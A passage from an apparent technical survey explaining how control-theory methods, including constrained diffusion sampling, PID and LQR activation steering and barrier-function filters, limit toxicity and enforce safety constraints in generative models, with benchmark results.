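Inside the set, the score may fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. Outside the set, the score has to rise. A run usually starts outside because it starts from noise. With $\kappa = 5$ and a run of length 1, the violation shrinks to at most 0.7% of its initial size. It doesn't quite reach zero, but this matters little in practice. In two tests with simulated walking robots, the finished plans broke the limit by less than a ten-millionth.

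A strict barrier can also trap a plan. Once a point on the path satisfies the limit, the barrier prevents it from ever violating the limit again, so a point that noise has placed on the wrong side of an obstacle cannot pass through to the other side. Xiao and colleagues offer two remedies. One allows violations but penalizes them, then forbids them towards the end of sampling. The other starts with a limit loose enough for the noisy sample to meet and tightens it step by step.

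### Why noise and limits conflict

A sample that meets the limit when finished usually violates it while it is still mostly noise. In the toy data set with outcomes +1 and −1, suppose that only finished values of at least 0.5 are allowed. When the mixture is 80% noise, noisy copies of +1 have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so about 65% of them lie below 0.5. Projection would move all of these to exactly 0.5, although none of them needed correcting. At 20% noise, only 7% lie below the limit.

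The toy sampler recovers because +1 is the only safe outcome. A real plan has many safe versions, and the noise helps determine which one the sampler produces. Limits that link several numbers disrupt sampling more. In a maze test described below, a plan has 2,304 numbers, and the equations of motion impose 1,532 conditions on them. Random noise almost never satisfies these equations, and projecting it onto them removes about two-thirds of its variance. The denoising network then receives a sample with far less noise than it was trained on at that step. Christopher and colleagues acknowledge that projecting noisy samples pulls them away from the distribution the model has learned.

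### DiRecT, line by line

Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026), in *DiRecT*, apply the limit only to the finished plan. Their starting point is the control problem with input energy and a terminal cost $C$, with the added condition that the finished sample must lie in $S$. The method, which the three developed at MIT, approximates the solution by receding-horizon control with a one-step plan:

1. Take an ordinary denoising step, including its fresh noise, to get a provisional noisy plan $\bar{x}$.
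2. Compute the clean-sample prediction $\hat{x}_0$ from $\bar{x}$.
3. Find the allowed plan $y$ that best combines closeness to this prediction with a low cost.
4. Shift the noisy plan to $\bar{x} + \alpha\,(y - \hat{x}_0)$ and return to the first line. At the last step, output $y$ itself.

The third line solves

$$\min_{y \in S}\; \lambda\, C(y) + \frac{\alpha^2}{2 g^2 \Delta t}\,\|y - \hat{x}_0\|^2 ,$$

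where $\alpha$ is the share of clean signal in $\bar{x}$, $g$ is the strength of the sampler's noise and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. The second term is the input energy of the shift that the fourth line makes.

The weight on closeness grows as the noise clears, because $\alpha$ rises towards 1 and $g$ falls. With 32 steps and the common schedule $\alpha = \cos(\pi t/2)$, the weight is about 0.4 a quarter of the way through the run, 2.8 halfway through and 100 at the last step. The cost can therefore reshape the plan early on, but later the plan stays close to the prediction. The weight has no effect on the limit. Without a cost, the weight drops out and the third line projects the clean prediction onto $S$.

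The fourth line is approximate. Tweedie's formula relates a noisy sample to its clean prediction through the score, and the method assumes that the score stays the same when the sample moves. This avoids passing gradients through the network, as in the $K=1$ version of MPC-Flow, but the assumption is poor at high noise. In the toy example at 80% noise, a sample at −0.5 has a clean prediction of −0.155, and the nearest allowed value is 0.5. The rule shifts the sample by 0.13, which moves its prediction only to −0.115. At 20% noise, the rule shifts a sample at −0.5 by 1.2, and the prediction jumps from −1 to +1. Early corrections can therefore fall well short of the limit, leaving later ones to make up the difference. Giaretta and colleagues corrected only the second half of the denoising steps in most of their experiments.

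### Results in the maze

In the Maze2D test, a ball has to roll to a target while avoiding obstacles that were not in the training data. Each method generated one plan per run, and a simple feedback controller made the ball follow it. The table shows the share of 100 runs without a collision, the task score (which does not penalise collisions), and the time to generate a plan. The narrow version leaves less room between the obstacles.

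| Method | Broad: safe runs | Score | Seconds | Narrow: safe runs | Score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 1.60 | 0.3 | 0% | 1.60 | 0.3 |
| Gradient guidance | 4% | 1.59 | 3.6 | 0% | 1.62 | 3.6 |
| Projected diffusion | 22% | 1.12 | 46 | 78% | 0.16 | 113 |
| SafeDiffuser, strict | 4% | 1.19 | 149 | 0% | 0.74 | 510 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 52% | 0.91 | 487 | 37% | 1.16 | 1,424 |
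| DiRecT | 97% | 1.50 | 17.7 | 94% | 1.62 | 98 |

DiRecT was by far the safest method and kept nearly the full task score, but it took 56 times as long as unsteered generation on the broad task and about 300 times as long on the narrow one.

On the broad task, all the plans from projected diffusion and SafeDiffuser avoided the obstacles, but collisions happened when the ball tried to follow the plans. The written limits covered the added obstacles and the ball's motion but not the maze walls, which the model had learned only from its training data. Many of the plans met the limits by running through walls. This may also explain why 78% of projected diffusion's runs on the narrow task were safe but its score was only 0.16, since a ball stuck behind a wall cannot hit an obstacle further on.

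The comparison is somewhat harsh on projected diffusion and SafeDiffuser, because Giaretta and colleagues added the equations of motion to both as strict conditions, and noisy samples cannot meet such equations. SafeDiffuser had done far better in its own maze tests, where the strict version met its limits to within rounding error, although its average score was 0.77, compared with 1.02 without steering.

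### Robot arms, teams of robots and pushed blocks

A robot arm had to reach a line on the far side of six pillars, with further forbidden regions added at test time. It planned 16 moves ahead, carried out four and planned again. DiRecT took 0.7 seconds per plan and reached the target safely in all 100 runs, though that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. Gradient guidance, which only discourages violations, was safe in 88% of runs, projected diffusion in 77%, strict SafeDiffuser in 37% and the unsteered planner in 6%.

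Another experiment planned paths for up to 20 robots at once, with a speed limit and no collisions allowed. The most relevant baseline for choosing between methods generated plans without steering, then projected them onto the allowed set once at the end. The table gives the share of plans that met every constraint with 20 robots and the strictest speed limit.

| Map | One final projection | DiRecT |
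|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0% | 76% |
| Central block with one-way traffic | 0% | 95% |
| Two narrow corridors | 1% | 72% |
| Four drop-off areas | 3% | 98% |

On the map with the central block, even with 128 plans per batch, only 1% of the final projection's batches contained a usable plan. Every DiRecT batch did, though DiRecT took about twelve times as long. On the same map with eight robots and a looser speed limit, 98% of the plans from a single final projection met the limits, compared with 100% for DiRecT, and the final projection took less than a tenth of the time. Steering is therefore worth the extra computation mainly when the limits are tight.

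In the PushT test, two agents each pushed a T-shaped block to a target under a hard speed limit, with a soft cost that favored different paths. The unsteered model kept to the speed limit in 65% of samples and DiRecT in all of them, with almost the same task score (0.92 against 0.93). Another method, which projected every step, also met the limit every time, but its paths were less varied and it took 0.49 seconds per plan, compared with 0.37 for DiRecT.

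Some recent work still corrects every step. In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) use barrier functions to guide the denoising and model predictive control to refine the plan at each step. They report that the method was safer and completed more tasks than earlier planners in simulations of a robot arm, and they also tested it on a real arm.

### What the guarantee covers

Giaretta and colleagues prove that the finished plan satisfies the limit if the last subproblem has a solution and the solver finds it. The proof takes one line, because the method outputs that solution. It doesn't depend on the earlier steps, so projecting once, at the end, gives the same guarantee.

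Steering changes how often the condition holds and how good the result is. With 20 robots, the solver almost never reached an allowed plan within its fixed number of iterations when it started from an unsteered one. In the microscope images, a final projection reached the allowed set but spoiled the picture. The maze and robot-arm tests did not include a final projection, so they cannot show how much of DiRecT's advantage came from steering before the last step.

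The guarantee also covers only the plan. In the maze, every plan from DiRecT avoided the obstacles, but 3% of runs on the broad task and 6% on the narrow one ended in a collision because the ball did not follow the plan exactly.

For image and text safety, the larger difficulty is that someone has to write the limit down. An elliptical obstacle in the maze has a formula,

$$\left|\frac{p_1-c_1}{r_1}\right|^2 + \left|\frac{p_2-c_2}{r_2}\right|^2 \ge 1 ,$$

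where $(p_1, p_2)$ is the ball's position, $(c_1, c_2)$ is the centre and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the half-widths. "Not harmful" has no such formula. A designer can substitute a classifier and require its score to stay below a threshold, but then the guarantee concerns the score. An optimiser may also find outputs that the classifier misjudges, just as the search by Sabour and colleagues exploited loosely worded questions. Christopher and colleagues describe how to represent complex constraints for large, general-purpose models as an open problem.

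### Limits on text

In ordinary decoding, a token can't be changed once it is emitted, so a program has to enforce the limit before every token by checking whether an allowed ending is still reachable. For a format such as a valid date, the program can assign zero probability to every token that would make a valid ending impossible. For toxicity, the result of the check depends on words the model has not yet written.

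Diffusion language models remove part of this difficulty. They typically begin with a row of blanks and fill in many positions at each step, so a program can examine a rough draft of the whole text throughout. *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2026) notes that the usual methods for constraining text rely on left-to-right generation, so they do not carry over to these models.

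Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, adapt projection to such models. The state is a table of probabilities with one row for each position in the text. At each step, the program looks for the table $y$ closest to the model's own table $x'$ whose most probable text is allowed:

$$\min_y\; \mathrm{KL}(x'\,\|\,y) \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max(y) \in S .$$

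This method applies its limit at every step, but to the current best guess at the whole text, much as DiRecT applies its limit to the clean-sample prediction. To limit toxicity, it uses a classifier trained on labelled internet comments and raises a penalty on excess toxicity until the draft is within the limit.

The table shows results for 1,000 toxic prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower is better. A third model rated coherence from 0 to 100. PPLM is an older method that steers GPT-2 with gradients.

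| Model | Toxicity above 0.25 | Above 0.75 | Mean perplexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 33.2% | 13.1% | 18.8 | 42.7 |
| GPT-2 with PPLM | 16.1% | 4.0% | 46.4 | 18.9 |
| MDLM, unsteered | 32.1% | 17.2% | 46.7 | 20.0 |
| MDLM, limit of 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 61.6 | 20.2 |

Every sample met the toxicity limit, and the text became less fluent but no less coherent. However, MDLM's coherence was already very low, so it had little room to fall. Toxicity was also measured by the same classifier score that the program had just optimised, so the absence of violations shows that the optimisation worked, but not whether people would find the texts harmless. Cardei and colleagues ran a stricter check on molecules, using a separate program to assess whether a laboratory could make each one. They found no violations there either, but under the tightest limit the number of valid molecules fell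 to 353, from 895 for the unsteered model. *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation* (2025) likewise reports no toxicity violations at any threshold, on prompts from the same collection.

In a test of 200 samples with the toxicity settings, the median computation time was 12 seconds per text, but the mean was 259 seconds because some drafts needed a very long search. *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* reports an overall slowdown of 5 to 20 times. Starting the projection later in the run saved time and still produced no violations, so the early corrections aren't needed to enforce the limit for text either.

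Cardei and colleagues also asked for sentences with a given word third from the end. Unsteered MDLM failed 97.5% of the time, and the constrained version never failed. They consider this kind of task a basic weakness of models that write from left to right, and the small ones they tested failed at least 93% of the time. But their training examples for the task came from GPT-4, which also writes from left to right, and they describe GPT-4 as good at the task.

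When a rule can be stated exactly, the guarantee no longer depends on a classifier or a numerical search. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) handles any rule that a *finite automaton* can check, such as a list of banned phrases. A finite automaton is a program that reads the text once, token by token, with fixed memory. At each denoising step, the method samples exactly from the model's current predictions, restricted to texts that obey the rule. It does not cover rules that need unlimited memory, such as matching brackets nested to any depth. The paper also warns that a command to an outside tool or database can follow the required format and still be malicious.

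## Computing feedback corrections across network layers

Activation steering acts inside the network, before the model produces a word, so it can target a trait such as rudeness, whereas a list of banned phrases can only stop particular words. The simplest form, open-loop steering, adds the same vector every time, while closed-loop steering adjusts the size of each correction based on the measured activation.

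*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, in models that control robots, applying a constant change to activations often makes the robot fail at its task because the change doesn't adapt as the surroundings change. Its method instead sets the strength of the change based on the gap between the desired and current values of a quantity such as height.

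### PID steering and the objection to it

The thermostat described earlier let the room settle at 18 °C instead of 20 °C on a colder day. Proportional control supplies extra heat only while the room is too cold, so some error has to remain. Engineers fix this with an *integral* term, which adds up past errors and keeps growing until the room reaches 20 °C. This sum can carry the temperature past the target, so they often add a *derivative* term, which responds to how fast the error is changing and reduces the overshoot. Engineers call the three terms together PID control.

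In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues apply this to layers. Let $r(k)$ be the ordinary steering vector at layer $k$, the average activation with the wanted trait minus the average without it. PID steering adds

$$u(k) = K_p\, r(k) + K_i \sum_{j<k} r(j) + K_d\,\big(r(k) - r(k-1)\big).$$

If the differences at three successive layers are 4, 3 and 2.5 along some direction, and the three gains are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the correction at the third layer is 2.5 + 0.7 − 0.025, or about 3.2. With only the first gain, it would be 2.5.

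Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory on a randomly initialised network with 150 layers and on the language model Qwen2.5-3B. With the proportional term alone, the average difference between the two sets of texts levelled off above zero. The integral term brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

On 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, PID steering cut the share of Llama 3 8B's continuations that a classifier labeled toxic from 5.80% to 0.72%. With only the proportional term, the share was 1.21%, about one standard deviation higher across the ten runs. When a language model was used as the judge instead, full PID steering cut the share from 15.0% to 4.4%, a smaller relative reduction.

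In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) object that PID steering is effectively open-loop because the program computes its signals in advance. Each $r(k)$ is an average over a data set. In one version, the program passes the data through the steered earlier layers before computing the next $r(k)$, so each vector accounts for the effect of the previous ones. But this process ends before anyone uses the model, so a harmless text and a toxic one receive exactly the same vectors.

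The objection is correct for every version that adds the vector. It is weaker for a variant that removes the activation's component along the vector, because the size of that component depends on the current text.

### How later layers change a correction

Every later layer transforms the correction, so measuring the current activation is not enough either. For three language models, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed each layer's Jacobian, which describes how a small change to the layer's input changes its output. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B consists of 4,096 numbers, but only about seven independent directions of change effectively survive from the first layer to the last. A correction at an early layer may therefore largely vanish if it lies outside those directions.

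In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. It reverses more when the previous layer's contribution is stronger. They suggest this is one reason steering often needs very large pushes. A controller can allow for such effects if it has a model of how each layer responds to small changes.

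### A direction and a target for each layer

Skifstad and colleagues build such a controller, *Activation-LQR*. They published it in April 2026, and it appeared at ICML. To reduce toxicity, they run a set of benign prompts and a set of toxic prompts through the model and record the activations at the last token. At each layer $k$, they subtract the average toxic activation from the average benign one. The difference has length $\mu_k$ and direction $v_k$, a unit vector.

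During generation, the program measures the activation $z_k$ along this direction and compares it with a target, the *setpoint*:

$$\text{measured} = v_k^\top z_k, \qquad \text{target} = \lambda\,\mu_k .$$

Activations differ in size from layer to layer, so multiplying by $\mu_k$ scales the target to each layer. The user sets the steering strength by choosing $\lambda$. The smallest change that brings the activation exactly to the target is $v_k$ multiplied by the gap between the two values.

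Suppose toxic prompts average 2 along $v_k$ and benign prompts average 5, so $\mu_k = 3$. The target is 3 when $\lambda = 1$, which is less benign than the average benign prompt, and 6 when $\lambda = 2$. The controller corrects errors in both directions, so at $\lambda = 1$ it would push a text that measures 5 towards the toxic side. A safety filter would leave that text unchanged. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) found that steering only selected tokens preserves fluency better than steering all of them.

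### Working backwards from the last layer

The *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR), which dates from 1960, finds the best inputs for a system with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. Transformer layers are not linear, so Skifstad and colleagues approximate each one by its Jacobian $A_k$ at the average benign activation. If $\delta z_k$ is the departure from the desired activation, then

$$\delta z_{k+1} \approx A_k\,\delta z_k + u_k .$$

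The cost sums $\delta z_k^\top Q_k\,\delta z_k$, which penalises missing the target, and $u_k^\top R\,u_k$, which penalises the intervention. The matrices $Q_k$ and $R$ set the balance between these penalties.

For this problem the value function has a simple form, $\delta z_k^\top S_k\,\delta z_k$. The program sets $S$ at the last layer equal to the final penalty $Q$ and works backwards with the *Riccati recursion*:

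$$K_k = (S_{k+1} + R)^{-1} S_{k+1} A_k, \qquad S_k = Q_k + A_k^\top S_{k+1}(A_k - K_k).$$

The best input is $u_k = -K_k\,\delta z_k$, so $K_k$ is the gain at layer $k$.

Consider two layers and an activation that is a single number. Let each layer enlarge a departure by 20%, so $A = 1.2$. The input has a price of $R = 1$, the final error has a penalty of 1, and errors along the way cost nothing. (Some changes do grow like this: Fernando and Guitchounts found that 17 to 30% of the modes in Llama 3.1 8B's middle layers expand.) Starting from $S_3 = 1$, the recursion gives

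$$K_2 = \frac{1 \times 1.2}{1 + 1} = 0.60, \qquad S_2 = 1.2 \times 1 \times (1.2 - 0.60) = 0.72, \qquad K_1 = \frac{0.72 \times 1.2}{0.72 + 1} \approx 0.50 .$$

The gain is lower at the first layer because the second layer will also make a correction. For an initial departure of 1, the first correction is 0.50 and leaves a departure of 0.70. The second correction is 0.42 and leaves a departure of 0.42, compared with 1.44 without corrections. The first correction is still larger because the next layer magnifies its effect.

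Looking ahead matters more when the layers shrink departures on their own. With $A = 0.8$, the gains are 0.19 and 0.40. A controller that treated every layer as the last would use 0.40 both times, and its total cost would be 0.21 instead of 0.16 because it would correct too strongly for an error that was already shrinking. The rise in gain from the first layer to the second depends on leaving intermediate errors unpenalized. In the example with $A = 1.2$, a penalty of 1 on the error between the two layers raises the first gain from 0.50 to 0.76.

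Activation-LQR applies these gains to the gap along $v_k$, which gives its final rule:

$$u_k = (\text{target} - \text{measured})\; K_k v_k .$$

The program measures the activation at the layer's input but adds the correction to its output, so $K_k v_k$ has to account for how the layer transforms $v_k$. Suppose $v_k$ is (1, 0) and the layer turns it into (0.9, 0.3). If $S$ and $R$ are both the identity matrix, $K_k v_k$ is (0.45, 0.15). If the target is 6 and the measurement is 4, the correction is twice that, (0.9, 0.3), which has a nonzero second component even though $v_k$ does not.

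The vector $K_k v_k$ is the same for every text, and only the strength of the correction depends on the measurement. The plan ends at the last layer and starts again for the next token, so the method doesn't take later tokens into account.

### How far the linear approximation holds

Reusing one set of gains for every text requires each layer's Jacobians to be similar across texts. Similar Jacobians also suggest that the layer is nearly linear over the activations it usually receives, since a function with a constant slope is a straight line. Skifstad and colleagues measured the similarity of 50 Jacobians at each layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, on a scale from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle. For prompts about a single topic, clouds, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. Other models showed similar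 patterns.

However, this score compares only the strongest output directions. Two Jacobians that responded to entirely different input directions would still score 1 if their outputs pointed the same way with the same strength, so a high score is weaker evidence of linearity than it seems. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) constructs linear maps that reproduce a model's output exactly, but each map is exact for only one input and must be recomputed for the next.

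An average Jacobian can be useful even where individual Jacobians vary. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a tool by Gurnee and colleagues that reads and edits activations using Jacobians averaged over many texts. The tool works best in a band of middle layers, where Skifstad and colleagues found the lowest similarity between individual Jacobians.

They also prove a limit on how far the activations can stray from the average benign path:

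$$\|\delta z_k\| \le \|\Phi_{k,1}\|\,\|\delta z_1\| + \sum_{i<k} \|\Phi_{k,i+1}\| \left( \|\varepsilon_i\| + \tfrac{L_i}{2}\|\delta z_i\|^2 \right).$$

Here $\Phi_{k,j}$ is the product of the matrices $A - K$ from layer $j$ to layer $k-1$ and describes how much of an error survives. The term $\varepsilon_i$ arises because an average of many paths is not a path the network would follow. The constant $L_i$ limits how quickly the layer's slope changes. In the two-layer example, $A - K$ is 0.70 in the first layer and 0.60 in the second, so an initial error of 1 shrinks to 0.42 and an extra error of 0.1 from the first layer shrinks to 0.06. If $A - K$ enlarged errors instead, the limit would grow from layer to layer.

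The theorem assumes that the controller responds to the whole departure from the benign path, but the actual rule responds only to the part along $v_k$. A second result bounds the error in the measured feature, but it assumes that the benign path already meets the target. In the example with averages of 2 and 5, that assumption fails at $\lambda = 2$, where the target is 6.

The actual errors stayed below the limit in ten runs on Gemma-2-2B and on other models. With adversarial prompts the limit became looser, but the errors remained stable. Skifstad and colleagues estimated $L_i$ from a sample of prompts, so the limit is not guaranteed to hold for prompts they didn't try.

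Even a strict guarantee would ensure only that the feature's value, measured along $v_k$, is close to its target. The text could still be harmful if $v_k$ does not capture that kind of harm.

### Toxicity results

Skifstad and colleagues tested eight open models on 1,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts and repeated the test five times. A separate classifier classified the continuations. The controller did not use this classifier during generation, but the researchers tuned every method partly on its outputs. They also built a "setpoint PID" controller that measures the same gap to the same setpoint as Activation-LQR. It is closed-loop but uses no Jacobians, so comparing it with Activation-LQR is the best test of what the LQR calculation adds.

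The table shows the share of toxic continuations and the perplexity of the text, where lower is better for both.

| Model | Toxic: no steering | PID steering | Setpoint PID | Activation-LQR | Perplexity: no steering | Setpoint PID | Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40% | 1.50% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 8.9 | 192 | 11.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.86% | 0.80% | 0.18% | 9.0 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
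| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40% | 0.34% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 9.0 | 376 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.70% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 6.74 | 8.10 | 8.35 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26% | 0.96% | 0.20% | 0.14% | 8.3 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 3.52% | 0.60% | 0.12% | 8.3 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% | Not tested | 0.28% | 0.22% | 8.6 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64% | Not tested | 2.32% | 1.12% | 7.7 | 6.7 | 7.9 |

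For Llama-3-8B, Activation-LQR reduced toxic continuations from about 257 in 5,000 to 6. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, hardly changed. The share of toxic continuations also fell on prompts from another collection of toxic comments, from 7.18% to 0.24%. The reduction was only fivefold on the 70-billion-parameter model, and perplexity more than doubled on Qwen-2.5-3B.

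Setpoint PID did nearly as well on some models, and on Qwen-2.5-32B the two methods were indistinguishable. Most of the benefit on that model seems to come from measuring the activation against the setpoint. The Jacobians helped most on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-3B, where setpoint PID raised perplexity to levels typical of incoherent text.

A further test used only highly toxic prompts and varied $\lambda$. At low values, setpoint PID removed more toxicity than Activation-LQR. At $\lambda = 2$, setpoint PID's output became incoherent on most models, while Activation-LQR still produced varied text at 2.5. But the same $\lambda$ steers by different amounts in the two methods, so comparing them at settings with similar variety is fairer. On Llama-3-8B, Activation-LQR then did better, with 1.3% toxic texts against 2.7% for setpoint PID, when about 54 to 55% of word pairs were distinct in both.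 On Gemma-2-2B, setpoint PID did better, with 0.4% toxic texts against 1.0% and slightly more variety.

### Truthfulness and running costs

Skifstad and colleagues measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions based on common misconceptions. Two trained judges rated whether each answer was true and whether it was informative, and the score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. This prevents a model from scoring well by declining to answer. Activation-LQR raised the score of Qwen-2.5-14B from 53 to 76 but lowered its MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 71.7%. On Llama-3-8B, it raised the score from 46 to 64 without lowering MMLU accuracy, while setpoint PID reached 63.

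ODESteer, a rival method that treats steering as a differential equation, had a better trade-off between truthfulness and MMLU accuracy on Qwen-2.5-14B, scoring 72 on truthfulness while keeping 78.1% on MMLU. The steering direction in these tests came from true and false answers in the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, so the results may overstate the gain on unrelated questions.

Activation-LQR slowed Llama-3-8B from 47 to 34 tokens per second on a consumer graphics card, about as much as setpoint PID did. Adding a fixed vector caused no measurable slowdown. The stored gain matrices added 2.0 GB to the model's 9.6 GB. Much of that extra memory seems avoidable, because the final rule needs only the vector $K_k v_k$ for each layer, and these would fit in about half a megabyte in total. Computing the Jacobians beforehand requires additional memory, and users have to tune $Q$, $R$ and $\lambda$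 by trial and error.

The controller can also track several features at once, each with its own direction and error. When Llama-3-8B continued the phrase "Once upon a time", raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 2.5 increased the share of stories about football from 14% to 90% and of those about church from 2% to 62%. The same controller can steer a model towards unwanted behaviour if someone gives it a harmful target.

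### Extending the controller to video

A video model runs all its layers at every denoising step, so a controller has to plan across both layers and steps. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (Hong, Chan and colleagues, 2026) joins them into one sequence, which runs through the layers of one denoising step and then those of the next. Its method, *LA-LQR*, computes a separate correction for each layer at each step.

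The size of the activations is a serious obstacle. For a 41-frame video, one layer of Wan2.1-14B produces 88 million numbers, so a full Jacobian would have 88 million × 88 million entries and take up more than 30 petabytes. Hong and colleagues instead keep 64 directions, which they derive from 20 pairs of prompts that differ mainly in the unwanted feature. Each Jacobian then has only 64 × 64 entries, which the program can compute without forming the full matrix.

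The method takes its measurement from the video activations, but in the main tests it applies the correction to the text prompt's representation, adding the same vector to every token. Correcting the video activations directly also worked, but it caused visual defects more often.

The safety tests used fast versions of two models that need only four denoising steps, and GPT-4o judged whether each video contained the unwanted content. On T2VSafetyBench, LA-LQR reduced Wan2.1's average violation rate from 36.9% to 14.6%. The best competing method, SAFREE, which removes toxic directions from the prompt's representation, reduced it to 26.1%. With LA-LQR, pornographic content fell from 50% to 9.5% and gore from 42% to 14%, but 37% of the videos in the copyright category were still violations. On SafeSora, LA-LQR reduced HunyuanVideo-1.5's rate from 31.5% to 12.2%. Sexual content fell from 43.8%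 to zero, but violence fell only from 32% to 22.2%.

LA-LQR's videos also differed more from the originals than those of other methods, averaging 0.61 for similarity in meaning on T2VSafetyBench, compared with 0.67 to 0.83. Hong and colleagues argue that removing harmful content requires larger changes, which is plausible, since the methods with the highest similarity removed very little. But both tests used harmful prompts, so they don't measure how much the controller would alter harmless videos. The settings for Wan2.1 also varied by prompt category, which a service would not know in advance.

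The 64 directions can miss a harmful concept if the prompt pairs represent it poorly, and the linear approximation may be less accurate on prompts designed to defeat it. Hong and colleagues therefore recommend combining LA-LQR with a prompt filter or a check on the finished video.

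## Filters that act only near the safety boundary

Activation-LQR pulls every text towards its setpoint, including texts that were already harmless. A safety filter does nothing until a safety score gets close to zero, then makes the smallest correction that keeps the score from crossing zero. *Control barrier functions* are the standard way to build such a filter. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes how engineers use these functions to adjust a language model's commands to a machine before the machine carries them out. Applying the functions to the model's own text is harder because both the safety score and the dynamics are much less certain.

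### Stability, forward invariance and the barrier condition

A process is *stable* if it settles at a target. To prove this, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the process reaches the target. In the heated room, with 10 °C outside, a thermostat with a gain of 0.4 halves any deviation from 20 °C at each step. The squared deviation falls to a quarter each time, so it is a Lyapunov function. With a gain of 2, the squared deviation grows by 21% per step, so the proof fails.

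A process can be safe without settling. If the only requirement for a room is to stay above 17 °C, it is safe even if its temperature keeps wandering between 18 and 24 °C. Control theorists call this property *forward invariance*, meaning that a process that starts inside the safe set stays there.

The barrier condition that SafeDiffuser applies to noisy samples ensures forward invariance. With $h(x)$ as the safety score, which is zero on the boundary, $v$ as the base model's velocity and $u$ as the filter's correction, it reads

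$$\nabla h \cdot (v + u) \ge -\alpha\, h, \qquad \alpha > 0 .$$

The left side of the condition is the score's rate of change. If the condition always holds, then $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so a score that starts above zero stays above zero. If the score starts below zero, the violation shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha t}$.

The smallest correction has a simple formula. Any part of $u$ that runs along the boundary makes the correction larger without changing the score, so the best $u$ points straight along $\nabla h$ and is just long enough:

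$$u = \frac{\max(0,\; -\alpha h - \nabla h \cdot v)}{\|\nabla h\|^2}\;\nabla h .$$

A program can compute this without a search. However, the correction grows without limit as the gradient approaches zero, and the formula assumes that the state moves exactly according to $v + u$.

### Why one rate has opposite effects

Suppose the state is a single number equal to its own safety margin, and the model would move it at a velocity of −0.5.

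| Margin | Rate α | Lowest velocity allowed | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| 0.2 | 5 | −1 | None |
| −0.2 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| −0.2 | 5 | +1 | +1.5 |

A higher rate loosens the filter inside the safe set and tightens it outside. The rate also determines how close to the boundary the filter starts to act. With a velocity of −0.5, it starts at a margin of 0.5 when the rate is 1, and at 0.1 when the rate is 5.

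These numbers are velocities, which a filter in continuous time would keep adjusting. If a program checked the condition only once and then applied −0.5 for a whole unit of time, a margin of 0.2 would become −0.3, even though the rate of 5 allowed the move. For whole steps, engineers use

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

Language models also move in whole steps, so a theorem for continuous time does not automatically cover them.

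### LiSeCo: a boundary at every layer

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, use the simplest possible boundary, a flat one. For each layer, they train a *linear probe*, a classifier that multiplies the activation $x$ by a vector $W$ and converts the result into a probability that the text is toxic. If this probability exceeds a threshold $p$, the program adds

$$\theta = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - W^\top x}{\|W\|^2}\; W ,$$

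which moves the activation to the nearest point on the boundary. Otherwise it adds nothing. There is no rate $\alpha$, because each correction goes all the way to the boundary in one step.

For example, if $W$ has length 2 and $W^\top x = 1$, the probe gives a 73% probability of harm. A threshold of 50% requires a push of length 0.5, while a threshold of 0.5% requires a push of length 3.1. Cheng and Amo Alonso got their best results with the stricter threshold, at which the filter also changes activations that the probe considers 99% likely to be harmless. The filter's selectivity therefore depends on the designer's choice of threshold.

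LiSeCo was tested on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, with corrections at every layer after the eighth. The probes identified toxicity with about 90% accuracy, negative sentiment with about 80% and the language of a text with nearly 100%. The toxicity test used 160 to 186 prompts per model, half of which had led the unsteered model to write something toxic. After correction, the activations' probe scores were always in the requested range, as the theorem guarantees.

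The generated text followed the threshold less closely. Lowering the threshold steadily reduced the share of toxic and negative texts, but even extreme settings did not eliminate them. LiSeCo kept perplexity close to the unsteered model's and reduced negative sentiment about as well as the best rival method, AcT. The same classifier labelled the probes' training data and scored the outputs for toxicity and sentiment, so these tests probably overstate LiSeCo's effectiveness.

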